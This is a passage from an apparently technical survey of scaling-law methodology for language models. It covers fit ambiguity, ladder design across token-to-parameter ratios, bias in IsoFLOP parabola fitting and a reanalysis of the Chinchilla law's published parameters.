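More data can separate these two curves. With one run at each of the four scales, they differ by about 1.5 standard deviations under the best possible test. Running each scale four times would double that. Adding a single run at 10,000, where the curves differ by 0.021 nats, would help about as much but use three times as much compute as the repeats. Unlike the repeats, the larger run would also check the formula at a new scale.

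Some trade-offs between parameters are much less harmful. When *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) fitted a separate Chinchilla law for each optimiser, $A$ traded off against $\alpha$ and $B$ against $\beta$. This happens largely because of the choice of units. $A$ is the size of the model term at one parameter, far below the size of any real model. For models near a billion parameters, adding 0.01 to $\alpha$ and multiplying $A$ by 1.23 leaves the term almost unchanged. Writing the term as $c\,(N/10^9)^{-\alpha}$ removes most of this trade-off, because $c$ is then the size of the term within the range of the data. The trade-off between $E$ and the exponent comes from the shape of the curve, so changing units does not remove it.

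### Finding all the near-optimal fits

The usual fitting procedure returns one parameter setting and does not report others that fit nearly as well. Mlodozeniec and Frei study all the near-optimal fits, meaning those whose fitting loss is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. The fitting loss is the average Huber penalty over the runs, not the language model's loss. When near-optimal fits make very different predictions, Mlodozeniec and Frei call this a Rashomon effect, a term taken from a 2001 paper by the statistician Leo Breiman.

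Starting the optimiser from a grid of points can't guarantee that it finds the lowest minimum. Mlodozeniec and Frei get a guarantee from branch and bound, a method that rules out whole regions of parameter space at once. For a law in compute alone, they rewrite the formula as

$$L = E + c\,r^{s}, \qquad s = \ln\frac{C}{C_{\min}}, \quad c = kC_{\min}^{-\gamma}, \quad r = e^{-\gamma},$$

where $C_{\min}$ is the compute of the smallest run. Since $s$ is never negative on the ladder, raising $E$, $c$ or $r$ can never lower a prediction for any of the runs.

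A box is a range of values for each of the three parameters. For every run, the lowest values in the box give the lowest predicted loss, and the highest values give the highest. If a measured loss is not between these two predictions, every setting in the box misses it by at least its distance to the nearer one. Averaging the penalties for these minimum misses gives a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.

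For example, suppose $E$ and $c$ each lie between 1.5 and 1.6. For the smallest run $s = 0$, so the exponent $r$ drops out and the prediction lies between 3.0 and 3.2. If the measured loss is 3.40, every setting in the box predicts a loss at least 0.2 too low for that run.

The algorithm repeatedly splits boxes in half and tries the settings at their corners. It discards any box whose lower bound is worse than the best fit found so far. It stops when the lowest remaining bound is within the tolerance of that best fit, because no setting in the searched region can then improve on it by more than the tolerance. A variant searches for the highest and lowest predictions that near-optimal fits make at a chosen larger scale. Repeating this at many scales gives a band, the prediction envelope.

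Mlodozeniec and Frei took ten synthetic losses between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOPs, with 2 percent noise, and found two fits whose fitting losses differed by less than 0.12 percent. Both were certified to be within 1 percent of the minimum fitting loss. At 300 times the compute of the largest run, the two fits differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach a given loss. This gap comes from ambiguity in the data rather than poor optimisation, because both fits are almost as good as any fit can be.

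However, a gap this size is not typical. Mlodozeniec and Frei designed the example so that several laws would fit it well, and its noise is about seven times the variation between seeds in the 300-million-parameter runs.

### Four published ladders

They also examined four real ladders: 123 Chinchilla runs, 133 runs from Meta's Llama 3, 149 from Apple, and 81 from Delphi, an open set of models made for studying scaling. They fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla law to each ladder from 3,125 starting points, close to the standard procedure. They then searched for other settings with the same or a lower fitting loss, and compared predictions at 20 tokens per parameter and an extrapolation factor of 300. The fits' predictions of the compute needed to reach a target loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the ladder.

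Part of this spread comes from imperfect optimisation. The standard fits had fitting losses 2 to 180 percent above the minimum found by branch and bound. The search accepted any fit at least as good as the standard one, so a poor standard fit let in other poor fits. Using more starting points generally narrowed the range, but on the Llama 3 runs, a grid of 32 starting points found a better fit than a grid of 3,125 that did not contain those 32 points.

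The rest of the spread is ambiguity that would remain even with a perfect optimiser, and its size on these ladders is unknown. Certifying an envelope for five parameters at such tight tolerances would have taken more compute than was available, so the extreme fits came from local search. The search may have missed more extreme fits, so the true range at the same threshold could be wider. With the threshold set at the true minimum, the range would be narrower. The figures of 14 and 146 are therefore neither upper nor lower limits on the ambiguity in the data alone.

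### Envelopes and confidence intervals

The width of an envelope of near-optimal fits depends on a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The envelope has no associated coverage rate, so it is not a confidence interval.

For least squares with normal noise, there is an approximate way to choose a tolerance that does give a confidence interval. The 95 percent interval for the height of the curve at one scale contains the predictions of every setting whose sum of squares exceeds the minimum by no more than a fraction

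$$\frac{t^2}{n-p},$$

where $n$ is the number of runs, $p$ is the number of parameters, and $t$ is the usual multiplier, close to 2 for large samples. With ten runs and three parameters the fraction is 80 percent, so the 1 percent envelope in the synthetic example is much narrower than a confidence interval would be. For the four published ladders it is about 3 to 5 percent. The thresholds used there, 2 to 180 percent above the minimum, ranged from slightly too strict to far too loose. This comparison is rough, since the fits minimised the Huber loss rather than squared error.

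All of these ranges assume that the formula is right. In the synthetic example it was wrong, because the data came from a power law with a break and no irreducible loss. The exponent was 0.47 up to about $1.7\times10^{18}$ FLOPs and 0.33 beyond. A formula with a single exponent can reproduce this flattening only by approaching a floor. At 300 times the largest run, the certified envelope runs from 0.120 to 0.239, but the published constants of the true curve give a loss of 0.045. Every near-optimal fit therefore predicts at least 2.6 times the true loss.

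### Runs at a single ratio of tokens to parameters

Laws with separate terms for model size and data have another source of ambiguity, which depends on how the ladder was designed. Many ladders train every model at the same number of tokens per parameter. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show why such a ladder can hardly separate the two terms. Substituting $D = \rho N$ into the Chinchilla law gives

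$$L = E + AN^{-\alpha} + B\rho^{-\beta}N^{-\beta}.$$

If $\alpha = \beta$, the last two terms merge into $(A + B\rho^{-\alpha})N^{-\alpha}$. The runs then determine the sum in brackets but not $A$ or $B$ individually.

When the exponents are close but not equal, the difficulty can be measured. Increasing $A$ by one unit raises the predicted loss of run $i$ by $f_i = N_i^{-\alpha}$. Increasing $B$ by one unit raises it by $u_i f_i$, where

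$$u_i = \rho^{-\beta}N_i^{\alpha-\beta}.$$

If $u_i$ were the same for every run, a change in $A$ could exactly cancel a change in $B$. With the published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, $u_i$ changes by only 18 percent when model size grows 15-fold.

Suppose for simplicity that $E$ and the exponents are known. Least squares then gives estimates of $A$ and $B$ with covariance matrix $\sigma^2G^{-1}$, where

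$$G = \begin{pmatrix}\sum f_i^2 & \sum u_i f_i^2\\ \sum u_i f_i^2 & \sum u_i^2 f_i^2\end{pmatrix}.$$

The condition number $\kappa$ of $G$ is its larger eigenvalue divided by its smaller one. The standard error of the worst-determined combination of $A$ and $B$ is $\sqrt{\kappa}$ times that of the best-determined combination.

Let $F = \sum f_i^2$, and give each run the weight $f_i^2/F$ when averaging. The sum of the eigenvalues is $F(1+\overline{u^2})$, and their product is $F^2\operatorname{Var}(u)$. Dividing the square of the sum by the product gives

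$$\kappa + 2 + \frac{1}{\kappa} = \frac{(1+\overline{u^2})^2}{\operatorname{Var}(u)}.$$

For a small gap between the exponents, $N^{\alpha-\beta} \approx 1 + (\alpha-\beta)\ln N$, so

$$\operatorname{Var}(u) \approx \rho^{-2\beta}(\alpha-\beta)^2\operatorname{Var}(\ln N).$$

The condition number therefore grows as $1/(\alpha-\beta)^2$, and the worst standard error as $1/|\alpha-\beta|$. Kricheli and colleagues calculated condition numbers between 1,000 and 10,000 using the published Chinchilla exponents and their own 14 model sizes. When the exponents are also unknown and all five parameters are fitted together, their numerical calculations show the condition number growing as $1/|\alpha-\beta|^6$.

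### Good predictions from uncertain parameters

Uncertainty about $A$ and $B$ does not harm a forecast that depends only on their well-determined combination. Suppose $\alpha = \beta = 0.35$, and a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens has a reducible loss of 0.70. One setting of $A$ and $B$ might attribute 0.35 to model size and 0.35 to data, while another might attribute 0.175 and 0.525. Both settings give identical predictions for models of any size trained at 20 tokens per parameter.

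The two settings disagree at any other ratio of tokens to parameters. With ten times as much data for the same model, the data term falls to 0.45 times its size, and the predicted reducible loss is 0.51 under the first setting and 0.41 under the second. The settings also imply different optimal ratios. With equal exponents, the best split of compute makes the two terms equal, which happens at 20 tokens per parameter under the first setting and at about 460 under the second. So a ladder trained entirely at 20 tokens per parameter can support a forecast for a larger model at that ratio, but it can't show whether the ratio was a good choice. For such a ladder, Kricheli and colleagues recommend fitting one combined power-law term plus $E$, and not interpreting the separate contributions of model size and data.

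Varying the ratio of $D$ to $N$ across runs does not always separate $A$ from $B$. Kricheli and colleagues point out that $A$ and $B$ are completely confounded if the runs follow a curve on which $D^{-\beta}$ is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$, even if every run has a different ratio. The compute-optimal path is such a curve, since $\alpha A N^{-\alpha} = \beta B D^{-\beta}$ along it. A laboratory that trained every model at exactly the best ratio for its size could therefore fit the loss along that path but could not estimate $A$ and $B$ separately.

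### A test for ladder designs

With two or more well-separated ratios, $u$ varies between runs even when $\alpha = \beta$, because $\rho^{-\beta}$ varies. Kricheli and colleagues turn this into a test that can be applied before training. If every ratio uses the same model sizes and the exponents are nearly equal, the condition number is at most about

$$\frac{\left(1+\overline{\rho^{-2\beta}}\right)^2}{\operatorname{Var}(\rho^{-\beta})},$$

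where the average and the variance are over the ratios. A design passes if this is no more than a target, which they set at 100. With $\beta = 0.28$, the ratios 20 and 400 score 82 and pass, while 20 and 100 score 208 and fail.

They applied the test to 24 published designs, and 11 passed and 13 failed. The design of Hoffmann and colleagues, with ratios from 0.04 to 341, passed easily. The ladder for OLMo, a family of open language models, used ratios of 20, 40, 100 and 200 and missed the threshold by about a factor of two. Three designs had only one ratio and could not pass at any target. But most of the failures missed by less than a factor of four. Standard errors grow as $\sqrt{\kappa}$, so the uncertainty of the worst-determined combination relative to the best is at most about twice what it is in a design that just passes. Kricheli and colleagues describe such cases as a weakly determined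 split between model size and data, not an unusable fit.

The pass mark is also somewhat arbitrary. The simple formula ignores the gap between the exponents. With their ten training sizes, the exact condition number was 27 for the ratios 20 and 400 and 80 for the ratios 20 and 100, so both designs met the target. They therefore recommend screening designs with the formula first, then deciding with the exact calculation. But even the exact number depends on how the law is written: for the ratios 20 and 400, it rises from 27 to 27,186 when the same function is written with a different pair of scale constants, although its predictions don't change.

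For a new ladder, they suggest two widely separated ratios, with the same model sizes at both, spaced equally on a logarithmic scale. Adding a third ratio between them worsens the score but makes it possible to check the formula, which seems a worthwhile tradeoff. The wide spacing requires a lot of compute, since a run at 400 tokens per parameter uses 20 times as much as a run of the same model at 20. IsoFLOP experiments vary the ratio within each compute budget and can also pass the test, although the parabola method often used to analyse them has its own bias.

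### Training experiments with narrow and wide ranges

Kricheli and colleagues tested the effect of ladder design by training about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters on five text collections. One design used 12 ratios between 1 and 5 tokens per parameter. The other, with a similar number of runs, crossed ten model sizes with 12 dataset sizes from 10 million to 276 million tokens, which gave ratios from well below 1 to about 55. They fitted four scaling laws to the runs from each design and compared the predictions on the same held-out runs. Some of these held-out runs continued the first design, and others lay outside its range of ratios.

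The wider grid predicted better in 97.3 percent of 1,500 comparisons. Its average error was 0.156 nats, against 0.237 for the narrow design, even though the narrow design had the higher $R^2$ on its own training runs (0.985 against 0.953). The comparisons are not independent, because they come from 50 combinations of text, law and training stage, each fitted 30 times to the same runs with different random starts for the optimiser. The wider grid had the lower average error in 49 of the 50 combinations, so the result is still clear for models of this size.

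The wider grid had a smaller advantage on held-out runs that continued the narrow design's range of model sizes and ratios, where the narrow design should do well. The wider grid did better in 72 percent of those comparisons, and in close to half for two of the five text collections. On the other held-out runs, it did better in 98.7 percent of comparisons.

The proof that varied ratios predict better covers only ladders with a single ratio, whereas these experiments compare a narrow range of ratios with a wide one. When Kricheli and colleagues matched the number of runs exactly and used only narrow designs that failed the test, varied designs predicted better in 68.5 percent of the comparisons for the Chinchilla law, and in about half on the two collections of specialised text. In their reanalysis of ten public sets of runs from other groups, equal-sized varied designs predicted better in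 50 percent of the comparisons at the target of 100, no better than chance.

One possible reason is that a varied ladder reduces the uncertainty of the parameters but needs the formula to hold over a wider region. If the formula is slightly wrong, the added bias can cancel the gain, which is consistent with the paper's analysis of prediction error. Bias also explains part of the main result. For the law of Kaplan and colleagues, the narrow design predicted especially badly outside its range, even though it determined that law's parameters at least as well as those of the other laws.

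Even the wide design did not determine every parameter. In one pair of Chinchilla fits to the Wikipedia runs, the optimal model size grew as $C^{0.36}$ under the narrow design and as $C^{0.68}$ under the wide one. With ten times the compute, the optimal model would be 2.3 times as large under the first fit and 4.8 times as large under the second. In the second fit, $E$ fell to zero, the lowest value allowed, which can't be right for natural text. The losses of models this small are probably too far above the irreducible loss to determine it, so the 0.68 exponent isn't trustworthy even though it comes from the better design.

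## Simulations of the IsoFLOP method

In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true law, generates losses from it and checks whether a fitting method recovers that law. Czech and colleagues used simulations to test Approach 2, which fits a parabola to each IsoFLOP curve. If the generated losses contain no noise, any error must come from the method.

The simulations used 15 model sizes at each of five budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOPs and extrapolated the result to $10^{24}$ FLOPs. When the true law had $\alpha = \beta = 0.31$ and the runs were centred on the true optimum, Approach 2 recovered the optimum almost perfectly. With the published Chinchilla values, it still found the right exponent, but its optimal token counts were too low by the same percentage at every budget.

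### Why the parabola misses the minimum

A short calculation explains both results. Let $w = \ln(N/N^*)$ be the distance from the optimal model size on a logarithmic scale. At the optimum, $\alpha A N^{*-\alpha}$ and $\beta B D^{*-\beta}$ are equal. Call their common value $K$. The Chinchilla law along an IsoFLOP curve is then

$$L = E + K\left(\frac{e^{-\alpha w}}{\alpha} + \frac{e^{\beta w}}{\beta}\right) = \text{constant} + K\left(\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\,w^2 - \frac{\alpha^2-\beta^2}{6}\,w^3 + \dots\right).$$

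The cubic term makes the curve lopsided. If $\alpha > \beta$, the loss rises faster toward smaller models than toward larger ones. A parabola is symmetric, so the minimum of the fitted parabola shifts toward the flatter side, where the models are larger.

Suppose the runs are evenly spaced in $\log N$ from $N^*/k$ to $kN^*$, and let $h = \ln k$. Least squares replaces $w^3$ by a straight line of slope $\sum w^4/\sum w^2$, which is $0.68h^2$ for 15 runs. The lowest point of the parabola is therefore at about

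$$w = 0.114\,(\alpha-\beta)\,h^2.$$

Only $K$ depends on the budget, and it cancels, so every estimate of $N^*$ is wrong by the same factor. This shifts the line of $\log N^*$ against $\log C$ up or down without changing its slope, so the intercept is wrong but the exponent is unaffected.

With the Chinchilla exponents, the formula puts the token count 0.3 percent too low for runs within a factor of 2 of the optimum and 5.1 percent too low for runs within a factor of 16, as in the simulations. Czech and colleagues report intercept errors of 0.3 and 4.1 percent, but the 4.1 percent is the relative error in the logarithm of the constant, so it understates the error in tokens.

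### Runs that are not centred on the optimum

A laboratory can't centre its runs exactly on the optimum, which it doesn't yet know, and this causes an error even when $\alpha = \beta$. The IsoFLOP curve is then symmetric, but its curvature increases with distance from the minimum. A parabola fitted mostly to one side therefore has too much curvature and places its lowest point too close to the middle of the runs. Wider grids reduce this error because they include more of the curve on both sides of the minimum.

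Czech and colleagues simulated two ways of misplacing the centre of the runs. In the first, the runs at every budget were centred on three times the optimal number of tokens. In the second, the centre drifted from the true optimum at the smallest budget to three times the optimum at the largest. The table shows the error in the predicted token count at $10^{24}$ FLOPs, as reported in their web article on the same simulations. The last two columns are for a much less symmetric law, with $\alpha = 0.465$ and $\beta = 0.155$.

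| Range around the centre | Chinchilla, centred | Chinchilla, constant offset | Chinchilla, drift | Less symmetric, centred | Less symmetric, drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | −0.3% | +7.1% | +11.6% | −1.7% | +34.6% |
| Factor of 4 | −1.3% | +5.7% | +9.8% | −6.5% | +30.0% |
| Factor of 8 | −2.9% | +3.4% | +6.9% | −13.9% | +23.0% |
| Factor of 16 | −5.1% | +0.2% | +3.1% | −23.1% | +14.0% |

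The near-perfect result of +0.2 percent is a coincidence, since two errors happen to cancel.

A constant offset shifts the fitted line without changing its slope, so the exponent stays the same. Drift changes the exponent because the parabolas are nearly right at small budgets and increasingly wrong at large ones, which tilts the line. For the symmetric law and the narrowest grid, the exponent for tokens is about 0.504 instead of 0.500. The resulting error is 6.1 percent at $10^{24}$ FLOPs and grows with the target budget, whereas the error from a constant offset stays at 4.0 percent.

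Both problems appear in the published IsoFLOP curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek, where some grids are visibly off-centre, by amounts that vary between budgets.

### What a wrong split costs

An error in the token count matters only to the extent that it raises the loss. Czech and colleagues take the model size and token count that a method recommends for a budget $C$ and calculate the resulting loss from the true law. They then find the smaller budget $C_{\text{eq}}$ that would reach the same loss with the best split between model size and tokens. The wasted compute, $C - C_{\text{eq}}$, is the deadweight compute loss.

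The expansion above gives a simple approximation. A model whose size is off by $w$ has a reducible loss about $1 + \alpha\beta w^2/2$ times the optimum. The optimal reducible loss falls as $C^{-\alpha\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$, so the wasted share of the budget is about

$$1 - \frac{C_{\text{eq}}}{C} \approx 1 - e^{-(\alpha+\beta)w^2/2}.$$

For small errors, the wasted compute grows as the square of $w$. With the Chinchilla exponents, a token count 5.1 percent too low wastes less than 0.1 percent of the compute, and one 60 percent too high wastes 6.6 percent. So the bias from the shape of the parabola wastes almost no compute for a law like Chinchilla's. It starts to matter when the exponents are very unequal or the runs are badly placed.

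In the published estimates that Czech and colleagues collected, $\beta/\alpha$ is mostly between 0.8 and 1.4 for models of web text, although Kaplan and colleagues' older estimate implies 2.7. Larger imbalances occur for other data, such as a ratio of 3.4 for one family of protein models. In simulations at $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOPs with a narrow grid and a drifting centre, the waste was 8.0 percent for a model of audio and text with a ratio of 1.56, and 10.1 percent for a multimodal model with a ratio of 1.91.

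### The Llama 3 runs

In an example with real data, Czech and colleagues recovered the losses of Meta's Llama 3 IsoFLOP runs from a published figure. Their Approach 2 fit gave an exponent of 0.537 for tokens, the same as Meta's. When they extrapolated to $3.8\times10^{25}$ FLOPs, the budget of the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the token count from Approach 2 was about 60 percent higher than the one from a full Chinchilla surface fitted to the same runs by Approach 3. If the surface is right, following Approach 2 would waste 6.5 percent of the budget, which they price at \$1.4 million, with a 90 percent bootstrap interval from \$412,000 to \$2.9 million.

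The \$1.4 million price assumes an H100 chip that costs \$2 an hour and runs at half its peak speed, but at that speed the cost would be about \$2.8 million. The lower price would require about 980 trillion operations per second, roughly the chip's full peak for dense 16-bit arithmetic.

The simulated biases explain little of this 6.5 percent gap, so most of it must come from something else in the real runs. The surface fitted to Llama 3 is nearly symmetric, with $\beta/\alpha$ of about 0.97, and in a simulation on that surface, a narrow grid with threefold drift wasted only 0.2 percent of the budget.

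One filter removed individual outliers and runs that lay too far to one side of their parabola's minimum. Another removed whole budgets whose curves were too flat, meaning the 95 percent interval for the parabola's curvature included zero. After both filters, Approach 2 gave nearly the same answer as the surface fitted to the unfiltered runs. On the Chinchilla runs, the same filters reduced the waste from 37.9 to 12.5 percent of a budget of $5.8\times10^{23}$ FLOPs, so the methods still disagreed substantially there.

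The flatness filter suggests that noise is part of the problem, since a small error in the losses can move the minimum of a nearly flat parabola a long way. The IsoFLOP curves in *Neural Scaling Laws for Jet Generation* (2026), a study of models that generate particle-physics data, located the optimum poorly because they were flat and had no clear rise at small model sizes.

Nobody knows the true optimum for Llama 3, so the 60 percent is the difference between two methods' estimates, not a measured error. The surface used as the standard is also uncertain, because Mlodozeniec and Frei found a wide range of forecasts for these runs. The bootstrap interval does not account for the possibility that the formula is wrong.

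### Adding noise

Czech and colleagues fitted surfaces to six real IsoFLOP experiments and compared the residuals across budgets to choose a realistic noise model. In most of the experiments, they found no significant difference in the mean or variance of the residuals. This weakly supports their assumption that the noise in nats is equal at every budget. Some budgets had as few as six runs, too few to reveal a moderate difference in variance, and they made the comparison after removing outliers and adjusting the compute for each budget.

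They then compared the methods under conditions that favour Approach 2, with equal exponents, perfectly centred runs and noise of 0.01 to 0.05 nats. Approach 2 had no bias, but the variance of its exponent estimate was about eight times that of a surface fit, so it would need roughly eight times as many runs to be equally precise. One reason is that Approach 2 estimates three numbers for every budget and two more for the final line, while a surface fit estimates only five in total from all the runs.

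A harder test used the less symmetric law, a drifting centre, noise of 0.05 to 0.2 nats, and as few as two budgets with four runs at each. Over 9,216 fits, the largest error in the model-size exponent was 716 percent for Approach 2 and 44 percent for Approach 3 as Hoffmann and colleagues specified it. These worst cases are extreme, since even the lowest noise level is about six times the variation between random seeds in the 300-million-parameter runs.

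### Variable projection

The proposed replacement keeps the IsoFLOP runs, which vary the ratio of tokens to parameters as Kricheli and colleagues recommend, but drops the parabola.

The Chinchilla law is linear in three of its five parameters, and variable projection takes advantage of this. For fixed $\alpha$ and $\beta$, the law is a weighted sum of the known quantities 1, $N^{-\alpha}$ and $D^{-\beta}$, with weights $E$, $A$ and $B$, so ordinary linear least squares finds the best weights directly. The algorithm does this for each pair of exponents on a 32 by 32 grid, takes the pair with the smallest sum of squared errors, and refines it with a local search. A grid over all five parameters with the same 1,024 points would have only four values of each.

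Variable projection goes back to Golub and Pereyra in 1973. O'Leary and Rust, in *Variable Projection for Nonlinear Least Squares Problems*, say its main advantage is a better chance of finding the global minimum instead of a local one. In one noiseless example, reducing the search to two parameters lowered the condition number from about $3.5\times10^{11}$ to 11. This makes the minimum easier to find, but it does not help if the ladder cannot separate $A$ from $B$.

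Variable projection improves only modestly on a careful Approach 3. In the harder noisy test, its largest error was 34 percent, compared with 44 percent for Approach 3. The earlier web article described direct surface fitting as notoriously unstable and reported errors of up to 5 percent in $\alpha$ on noiseless data. The later paper found errors of about 0.00001 percent in a similar test and concluded that the usual objections to Approach 3 were unfounded or fixable. Its evidence therefore supports surface fitting in general more than it supports variable projection.

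A drawback of variable projection is that solving directly for $E$, $A$ and $B$ requires squared errors in the loss itself, which give outliers more influence than the Huber loss does. On 217 of the Chinchilla runs, $\beta$ was 0.459 with squared errors and 0.408 with a Huber loss, although the exponent for model size changed only from 0.567 to 0.557. The accompanying software, Open Athena's *vpnls*, now also offers the Huber loss.

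A surface fit isn't always possible. *Abra* (2026), a study of image-generating models, could not identify the five parameters from its ladder, so it reported no optimum from that method. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) fits a separate nonlinear curve within each of 18 narrow ranges of compute and finds that the optimal model size grows as $C^{0.52}$. A curve with the right lopsided shape avoids the parabola's shift without requiring one surface to fit every budget.

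### If the Chinchilla formula is wrong

All these simulations generate their losses from the Chinchilla law, which Czech and colleagues list as a limitation. This assumption favours surface fitting, which uses exactly that formula, over parabola fitting, which requires only that the loss curve be smooth near its minimum.

Videau and colleagues found that the Chinchilla law's errors were largest where model size and data were most out of balance, as they are at the ends of an IsoFLOP curve. On the Farseer runs, they also estimated the optimal number of tokens per parameter from the local slopes of the measured losses, without assuming either the Chinchilla law or their own coupled law. This ratio fell with compute, with an exponent of about −0.14. The coupled law gave an exponent of −0.11, while the Chinchilla law gave +0.03. At ten times the compute of the data, the optimal ratios predicted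 by the two laws differed by a factor of about ten. If the coupled law is right, following the Chinchilla law at that scale would waste more than a third of the compute budget.

The parabola would do better in that case if its runs were well centred and had little noise. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power does not move the minimum of an IsoFLOP curve or change the ratio of the cubic term to the quadratic one, so the formula for the parabola's shift still holds approximately. With the coupled exponents for Farseer, 0.32 and 0.39, and runs within a factor of 8 of the optimum, the estimated token count would be only about 3.5 percent too high.

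## Reanalyses of published fits and the width of their confidence intervals

The true parameters behind a published fit are unknown, unlike those in a simulation, but other researchers can refit the same runs and check whether they get the same parameters and uncertainty. Besiroglu and colleagues did this for the Chinchilla law and found that both differed from the published values.

### Recovering the runs from a figure

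Hoffmann and colleagues published their runs as a scatter plot in vector graphics, so the file contains the exact position and colour of every point. The position gives the model size and compute, and the colour gives the loss. Besiroglu and colleagues extracted 245 points from it. The colour scale has 256 shades for losses from 2 to 5, so neighbouring shades differ by about 0.36 percent in loss. Rounding to the nearest shade changes a loss by at most 0.18 percent, less than the typical variation of 0.27 percent between random seeds in the 300-million-parameter runs.

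They left out five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, whose losses were up to 70 percent higher than those of other models with similar compute. They then applied the published procedure to the remaining 240 runs, with the same formula, Huber threshold and grid of starting points.

| Parameter | Published | Refitted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
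| $A$ | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| $\beta$ | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |
| $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$ | 0.46 | 0.513 | 0.018 |

The published values of $E$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ in this table have more digits than those in the paper, because Besiroglu and colleagues found the extra digits in comments in the paper's source file.

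$E$ and $\beta$ each moved by about four standard errors. The fivefold change in $B$ is not significant by itself, since $B$ trades off against $\beta$. In a joint test of all five parameters, which allows for such trade-offs, the probability that chance alone would produce so large a difference is below $10^{-48}$. The test assumes that the 240 runs resemble a random sample of the more than 400 in the original study.

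### How many runs the published interval implied

Hoffmann and colleagues gave an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for $a$, the exponent that determines how the optimal model size grows with compute. With the refitted standard error of 0.018, an 80 percent interval has a width of

$$2 \times 1.28 \times 0.018 = 0.046,$$

and runs from about 0.49 to 0.54. It includes the estimates from Approaches 1 and 2, which were 0.50 and 0.49.

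Standard errors shrink as the square root of the number of runs, so narrowing the interval from 0.046 to 0.001 would take $46^2 = 2{,}116$ times as many runs, or $240 \times 2{,}116 = 507{,}840$. Besiroglu and colleagues print this product as 600,000, but that figure comes from rounding 0.046 up to 0.05, which gives $240 \times 50^2 = 600{,}000$. The published limits have only three decimals, so the true width could be as much as 0.002, which would take about 127,000 runs. All of these estimates far exceed the study's 400 to 500 runs, so the published interval was far too narrow.

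The published numbers were also inconsistent. The exponents for model size and tokens must add up to 1, so given the interval for model size, the interval for tokens should have been 0.545 to 0.546, but the paper gave 0.542 to 0.543. The unrounded values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ give $a = 0.4565$, which lies outside the published interval for $a$.

### Rounding and early stopping

Two separate mistakes made the published law fit badly. The first was rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28. An error of 0.0049 in an exponent sounds harmless, but the exponent applies to a number as large as $10^{11}$ tokens, and

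$$(10^{11})^{0.0049} \approx 1.13.$$

The rounded law therefore gives a data term of 0.342 nats at that size instead of 0.302, which is 13 percent too large. This error is about five times the standard deviation between seeds.

Besiroglu and colleagues measured how much of the misfit comes from rounding by converting the Huber loss into a probability distribution and comparing log-likelihoods. The log-likelihood was 562 with the rounded parameters, 838 with the unrounded ones and 880 with the refitted ones. Restoring the missing digits therefore closes 87 percent of the gap between the rounded and refitted parameters. The remaining difference of 42 is far too large to be due to chance.

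The second mistake was that Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber penalties over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the optimiser stop before it reached the minimum. This kind of optimiser moves downhill in steps and stops when the slope, or the improvement from the last step, falls below a fixed threshold. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it divides the slope and the improvement by the number of runs while the threshold stays the same. The slopes were small even before averaging, because at $\delta = 0.001$ the penalty for one run never changes by more than 0.001 per unit of its residual.

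Sebastian Borgeaud, a lead author of the original paper, confirmed this explanation. The optimiser also stopped early during the bootstrap, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values in each resample. The spread of the results was therefore a poor measure of the uncertainty in the data.

### From 70 tokens per parameter to 20

According to Besiroglu and colleagues, the published law implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the refitted law implies about 20, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues actually used for Chinchilla. The exact figure depends on the budget and on the rounding. The formulas for $N^*$ and $D^*$ give these results for Chinchilla's own budget of $5.88\times10^{23}$ FLOPs:

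| Parameters used | Optimal model size | Optimal tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published, rounded | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| Published, unrounded | 41 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refitted | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The unrounded law reaches 70 tokens per parameter at about seven times this budget. Although rounding caused most of the misfit to the data, correcting it only lowers the ratio from 93 to 59. The rest of the change comes from running the optimiser to convergence.

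After the correction, Approach 3 roughly agrees with the other two approaches. Their earlier disagreement had looked like a sign that the Chinchilla formula was wrong. The practical effect of the error would have been moderate. If the refitted law is right, training the 41-billion-parameter model would waste about 11 percent of the budget.

For budgets of $10^{26}$ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found the corrected fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter. Their interval depends on leaving out the five unusual runs. With those runs included, $a$ is almost unchanged at 0.512, but its standard error rises from 0.018 to 0.032, and $B$ becomes 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650. A bootstrap of the 240 runs cannot capture this sensitivity because none of its resamples contains the five runs.

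### A second extraction

Reading losses from colours may have added noise and widened the interval. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, addressed this possibility by decoding the IsoFLOP plot from the same paper, where each marker's height gives the loss. They recovered 115 runs, refitted the Chinchilla law and found $a \approx 0.50$, with an interval about 0.045 wide.

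That is almost the same width as Besiroglu and colleagues found. The close match is partly a coincidence, since an interval from 115 runs should be about 1.4 times as wide as one from 240 similar runs. But both intervals are more than forty times as wide as the published one, and colour can't explain the width of the 115-run interval.

Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval when they used a common shortcut, starting every resampled fit from the converged fit to the full data instead of refitting each one independently.

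This explanation is compatible with Borgeaud's and incomplete without it. A good optimiser will reach the nearby minimum from any reasonable start, so a shared starting point narrows the interval only if the refits stop before reaching that minimum. Besiroglu and colleagues skipped the grid of starting points in their bootstrap, but they used a different optimiser that came very close to the minimum without it, and their interval was wide. By contrast, when Li and colleagues refitted the 245 recovered points starting from the published coefficients, they got almost exactly the published law back, even though the full grid found a lower minimum.

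Early stopping explains both why the published interval was too narrow and why it was centred on 0.4545 instead of the right value, about 0.50. The shared starting point explains only the width, because starting from a converged fit gives a narrow interval around the right value.

### What scaling papers report

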